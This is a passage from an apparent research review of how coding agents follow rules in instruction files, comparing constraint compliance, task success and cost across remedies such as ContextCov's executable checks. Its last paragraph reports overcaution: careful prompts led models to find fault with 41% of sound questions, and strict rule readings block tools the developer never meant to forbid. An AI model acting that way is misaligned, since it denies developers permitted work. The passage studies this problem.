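A program can't check every rule. VS Code's file has a rule against changing one component by writing to another component's storage, and to check it, a program would have to work out which component owns the storage and what the code is meant to do. For reasons like these, 93 of ContextCov's 788 checks rely on a language model's judgement, and they only warn the agent rather than block it. A rule to stop and ask whenever two customer records seem to describe the same person would also take judgement to check.

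Even a simple check works only if its writer reads the rule correctly. A model that mistook the print rule for the usual advice to use logging instead of print would write a check that rejects print statements and allows logging. But a developer can inspect that check once, which is much easier than inspecting how an agent reads the rule on every run.

### The cost of closer compliance

Following constraints more often can come at the expense of the task itself. These figures compare results before and after a remedy:

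| Remedy and model | Met every constraint | Completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint repeated, Qwen3-32B | 43.8% → 59.3% | 70.0% → 63.8% |
| Constraint repeated, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1% → 21.7% | 31.7% → 22.4% |
| Executable checks, GPT-5.2 | 67.0% → 88.3% | 53.0% → 57.3% |

Repeating the constraint reduced the smaller model's correct answers by more than it increased its compliant ones. A third model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, improved only from 32.3% to 33.1% of constraints met, while its correct answers fell from 51.9% to 30.0%. The interruption may have disrupted the reasoning, or the models may have focused on the format of the answer instead of the maths.

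ContextCov's checks did not have this drawback. The extra rounds of work don't fully explain the higher success rate, because the agent could use just as many rounds with feedback from the second model and fixed only 52.3% of the bugs. But the checks made the average task longer, at 422 seconds compared with 328 without feedback.

Mittal reports that o4-mini's accuracy on single arithmetic problems fell from 93.3% to 85.9% when it also had to follow a formatting constraint. The paper's much larger drop, from 93% to 27%, compares a single problem without a constraint to three problems with one. These figures come from the prominent format, but they measure the effect of adding a constraint, not of making an existing one more prominent.

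Instruction files can also raise costs, because they give the model more text to process. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* found that they made coding agents more than 20% more expensive to run without improving task success, partly because the agents explored more files and ran more tests. Dhuri's short file of rules added only about 3 cents, or 4%, to the cost of each set of tasks for Claude Code. A neutral file of the same length cost about as much, so the content of the rules added almost nothing to the cost.

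Caution can also lead to needless objections. The careful prompts in *Cancer-Myth* made models find fault with 41% of sound questions. ContextCov risks similar false alarms by design, because it interprets ambiguous rules strictly. If an instruction file says "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing JavaScript packages), ContextCov blocks three rival tools throughout the project, even if the developer meant the rule for only one folder. Sharma argues that developers can correct a false alarm by making the rule more precise, whereas a missed violation may go unnoticed. That is reasonable when a developer is available, but an agent working unattended may have to abandon a good fix.
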